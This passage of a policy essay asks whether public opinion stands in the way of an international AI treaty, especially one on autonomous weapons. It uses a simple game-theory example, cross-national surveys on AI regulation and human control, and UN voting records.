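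Rivalry can block a treaty even when both governments want one. Suppose two governments would both be best off if neither built autonomous weapons, and each values that outcome at 3. Building the weapons is worth 2 to a government whatever its rival does, and holding back while the rival builds is worth 0. If a government thinks the rival will comply with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average, so it should hold back only if:

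3p > 2, or p > 2/3

A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to comply will build the weapons, even though both governments and both publics would prefer a world without them. Reliable inspections could raise that estimate above two-thirds, the level at which the government would choose not to build. Greater public support would help only if it also made the rival more likely to comply.

### Support for rules in 47 countries

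The widest evidence that publics agree comes from a 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, reported in full in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Overall, 70% of people agreed that regulation of AI "is needed", 17% thought it was not, and 13% were unsure. India was the only country where less than half agreed (48%). Elsewhere, agreement ranged from 57% in the United Arab Emirates to 86% in Finland, with China at 63%. In the 17 countries where the team had asked before, the overall figure was 71% in both 2022 and 2024, so this opinion seems steadier than many others about AI.

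The survey also asked respondents to rate five versions of the statement "I think AI systems should be regulated by…". Overall, 76% agreed with international law and regulation, and 9% disagreed. At least 60% agreed in every country. But respondents could agree with as many versions as they liked, and 65% agreed with regulation by the industry that develops or uses AI. The 76% therefore doesn't show how many would choose a treaty over leaving regulation to companies.

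Some people even agreed that international law should regulate AI without agreeing that AI needs regulation. In India, at least 60% of respondents agreed with the first statement and 48% with the second, so at least 12% must have agreed with only the first. They may have meant that any regulation of AI should be international, or they may tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content.

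Overall, 84% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it "allows for human intervention to correct, override, or challenge recommendations and output", which comes close to a human control requirement. Support for safeguards of this kind ranged from 69% in Japan to 89% in Turkey and Nigeria, a gap of 20 points, compared with 46 points on the AI doctor. People who would let AI diagnose them may still want a human to be able to overrule it.

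The same survey also contains the best evidence against this view. In India, 73% of respondents agreed that existing rules and safeguards for AI were adequate, as did 69% in China, compared with 23% in Japan, Finland and New Zealand. This range is wider than the one for the AI doctor. Most people in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates thought there was already too much regulation. The publics of two countries can therefore agree that AI needs rules but disagree about a treaty that would add more.

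### Seven countries, including China

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, drawn from online panels. Respondents first rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then chose one proposal from each of nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

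| Country | "AI requires regulation" (average, 1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Leaning to safety, but unclear | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
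| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

China has the highest average here but was below average in the Melbourne survey. That survey asked some respondents about a particular use of AI, which may have contributed to the difference. Chinese respondents also rated every proposal higher than others did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to response style. A choice between two proposals avoids that problem, so the last three columns are a better basis for comparing countries.

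Across all countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (about 56% against 44%). That understates the preference, because the two proposals in a pair had the same objective 43% of the time, and the objective couldn't affect the choice in those cases. When the objectives differed, the share choosing safety was:

(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.60

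People leaned only slightly towards international rules, which had an advantage of about 3 points over national ones. The same calculation gives 53% for international rules when the two proposals differed on this point.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that several governments' approaches to AI don't match what their publics want. The United States is their clearest example, because Americans preferred safety and government rules while their government has emphasised innovation and left much to companies. People with a degree, a high income and a professional or managerial job also cared less about safety relative to innovation than people with none of these, by about 8 points. Senior officials mostly belong to the first group, which might explain part of the gap between governments and their publics.

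But the argument is weaker for the two leading AI powers on the question that matters most for a treaty, which is whether rules should be national or international. The Chinese public preferred national rules, most strongly for AI in war, and Americans had no clear preference. The other five publics preferred international rules. Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to rank an outside body above their own government. Even so, this survey gives no reason to think that public pressure would push either government towards an international agreement.

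### Polls on a treaty, a pause or a ban

Researchers have rarely asked the same question about an AI treaty in several countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of surveys, lists four questions about an international AI treaty and five about banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Each set was asked in only one country. Average agreement was about 60% with a treaty and 63% with a ban.

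Slowing AI down has less support, at least in a poll that offered an alternative. Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, relaying a report by Politico in September 2026, covers the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. In each country, between 45% and 51% thought AI development had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks, while between 31% and 40% wanted companies to build more powerful models for their benefits. Opinion was similar across the six countries, but at most a narrow majority wanted a slowdown. The poll didn't cover China or any poorer country.

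Americans have answered more specific questions. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that 68% of voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a group that favours regulation, found that voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, so support for the bill might shrink if voters could choose a milder law. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported even broader support for keeping people in control of AI, at eight in ten Americans.

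### Public opinion and votes on autonomous weapons

Public opinion and government positions on autonomous weapons can be compared directly, because many countries have both a poll and a recorded vote at the United Nations. The table compares the Ipsos poll of 2020–21 with the votes on the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, in December 2023. It covers ten countries whose individual poll results were reported by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and others. Most of these countries stood out because their public opinion was extreme or because they were developing such weapons.

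| Country | Public opposed to the weapons | Government's vote on the resolution | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 76% | In favour | Yes |
| Turkey | 73% | Abstained | Partly |
| Hungary | 70% | In favour | Yes |
| Netherlands | 59% | In favour | Yes |
| Russia | 58% | Against | No |
| United Kingdom | 56% | In favour | Yes |
| United States | 55% | In favour | Yes |
| China | 53% | Abstained | Partly |
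| Israel | 53% | Abstained | Partly |
| India | 44% at most | Against | Yes |

The government's position matches public opinion in six countries, clearly differs from it in Russia, and partly matches it in three countries where the government abstained. Using the United States' 2025 vote against a later text would turn one match into a mismatch. Most of the 18 other countries in the poll would probably also be matches, since only 15 countries worldwide opposed the resolution or abstained.

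The matches are weaker evidence than they look. The resolution mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect countries' views, so a government could vote for it and still oppose a treaty, as the United States did. India's match may be a coincidence, because its government objected to the forum. The poll was also nearly three years old at the time of the vote, and Russia had since invaded Ukraine.

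The strength of public opposition doesn't predict the votes well either. Turks were more opposed to the weapons than Hungarians, Britons or Americans, yet Turkey abstained. By 2025, four of the five countries that the campaign named as especially active in developing the weapons had abstained or voted against a resolution, as had Turkey, a major exporter of drones. This fits the view that military interests matter more than public opinion, but evidence from ten countries and one non-binding vote can't prove it.

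An older YouGov poll, from October 2019, asked people in ten European countries whether their country should work towards "an international ban" on these weapons. According to Swissinfo's *Poll*, 13% said no and 14% didn't know or wouldn't answer, so about 73% were in favour. Support was 81% in Ireland and 72% in Switzerland. Human Rights Watch (2019), which helped found the campaign that paid for the survey, pointed out that none of the ten governments was then working for new international law on the subject.

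This apparent gap between publics and governments has narrowed. Belgium and Ireland, two of the ten, were among the countries that led the push for a binding protocol in Geneva in 2026. Their governments either adopted the public's view or changed course for other reasons, such as campaigning by other states. Under either explanation, public opinion was not an obstacle, and a treaty still failed because governments elsewhere refused.

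### Misunderstanding between cultures

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue that people often mistake misunderstanding for disagreement. They focus on East Asia's relations with Europe and North America, and argue that people usually underestimate how much misunderstandings, as opposed to fundamental disagreements, undermine trust. This could explain why diplomats and experts often describe cultural differences as a barrier, even if publics agree on so much.

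China's social credit system was mostly a collection of blacklists and local schemes, but many Western articles described it as a single score that the state gives every citizen. A European diplomat who believed those articles might conclude that Chinese officials reject privacy altogether, and never find out which limits on surveillance they would accept.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that some disagreements are real, but give two reasons why these need not prevent cooperation. First, countries don't have to agree about every use of AI. They can share rules on weapons even if they regulate AI in classrooms differently. Second, they can agree on a practical rule for different reasons. Two governments might both require a person to approve each air strike, one because it thinks killing by machine is immoral and the other because it fears that faulty software will start a war.

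The surveys support this argument in part. An American who knew only that the Chinese are enthusiastic about AI might be surprised by how strongly they agree that it needs regulation. But misunderstanding is a poor explanation for what happened in Geneva. After three years of talks, Russia seems to have objected to the word "negotiate" because it understood what the word would commit it to. Translating more documents and exchanging more researchers, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend, would help most where governments want an agreement but distrust each other's intentions, and would do little where a government wants the weapons.

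### Whether publics respond alike to a treaty's design

Climate policy provides better evidence on how people judge a specific treaty. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) showed pairs of hypothetical climate agreements to people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They randomly varied features such as the cost to households, how countries shared that cost, how many countries took part, and the penalty for missing a target.

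People were more supportive when an agreement cost less, shared costs in a way they considered fair, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on countries that broke it. Overall support for climate action differed across the four countries, but changes in an agreement's design affected support in similar ways. Negotiators can therefore probably make a change that wins support in one country without losing it in another, and a good design might win majority support in all of them.

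The finding could be specific to four rich democracies that are allies. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv ran a similar experiment on AI with 45,135 people in China, India, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in mid-2024. The hypothetical agreements included between 40 and 160 countries and differed in who wrote the proposal, what it covered and who enforced it. In preliminary results pooled across the six countries, broad membership increased support most, and some enforcement also increased it. People in all six countries preferred the United Nations to lead.

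Both experiments suggest that people worry about accepting limits that other countries don't, and that wide membership reassures them. That makes the refusal of a few powerful governments more damaging, because a treaty without the United States, China or Russia would be less attractive to voters in other countries. But publics don't respond alike to everything. In Lundgren and Tallberg's AI survey, making a rule international rather than national raised support in five countries and lowered it in China. People may also judge climate agreements, which are about shared costs, differently from limits on weapons, which could leave one country vulnerable to another.

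### When the costs and the rival come up

Most poll questions about regulation describe a rule without mentioning its costs, which opponents of a real treaty would emphasize. *Preferences over AI Regulation*, based on surveys in the same six countries as the experiment by Gallego and colleagues, found that support for regulation can be affected by arguments about its costs, AI's risks, and alternatives to government rules. One argument could therefore reverse the effect of another, and the final level of support would depend on which side voters heard more from.

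Public support for AI oversight doesn't always collapse when people hear objections. The AI Policy Institute paired most of its policies with the strongest objection to them and reported that Americans' support for oversight held up across different wordings. This is a better test than a plain question, but it covered only one country and domestic policy. When voters consider a foreign treaty, they must also consider whether other countries will comply. In the Politico poll that Vesti.az described, 44% of Trump voters wanted AI development to slow down, while 40% thought the United States must not fall behind other countries even if that meant extra risk.

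The strategic rivalry between the United States and China extends to their publics. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) reports parallel surveys in the two countries that asked how much people trusted various actors in the governance of AI. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. If voters put the chance of the rival complying below two-thirds, they would reach the same conclusion as the government in the example above.

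People who supported international cooperation and thought AI good for society trusted the rival more, and Li suggests that stressing shared benefits might reduce distrust. Generally trusting people may also be more open to AI, cooperation and foreign governments, in which case such messages would achieve little. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an earlier American experiment with messages about an arms race with China, and concludes that such messages need to explain the trade-offs between policies. Otherwise people may back both a treaty and a faster weapons programme.

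Similarly, people tend to support international rules more than they expect them to work. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), a poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, found that most wanted countries to cooperate on common threats even if it meant compromising on some national interests. The poll asked about cooperation in general, not about AI. In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Germans gave an average rating of 5.30 out of 7 to the statement that international rules help to secure peace, but only 4.26 to the statement that the international order can manage global crises effectively. The gap was nearly as large in the United Kingdom and France.

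### Broad but weak opinion

Even if support survived a debate, it might not be strong enough to change what a government does. In the 47-country survey, 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic, only 5% knew of one, although the EU's AI Act had become law there a few months earlier. People who don't know whether their country has any rules are unlikely to base their vote on whether it signs a new treaty, but the companies and armies that would have to change what they do will follow the text closely.

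AI is becoming a more prominent worry, though. In the Public First poll of 15 countries that GZERO Media reported in June 2026, slightly more than one person in three named the development of AI as a leading worry for the coming five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. But they could be worried about jobs, deepfakes or electricity bills as easily as weapons or the loss of human control. A government can respond to those worries with domestic laws and still refuse a treaty.

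Weak public opinion also undermines the claim that publics are the obstacle. If few people care enough about human control to punish a government for refusing a treaty, few will punish it for signing one either, unless opponents can turn the treaty into a dispute about jobs or national strength. Without such a dispute, leaders are largely free to sign or refuse, and their choice depends mainly on what they think their rivals will do.
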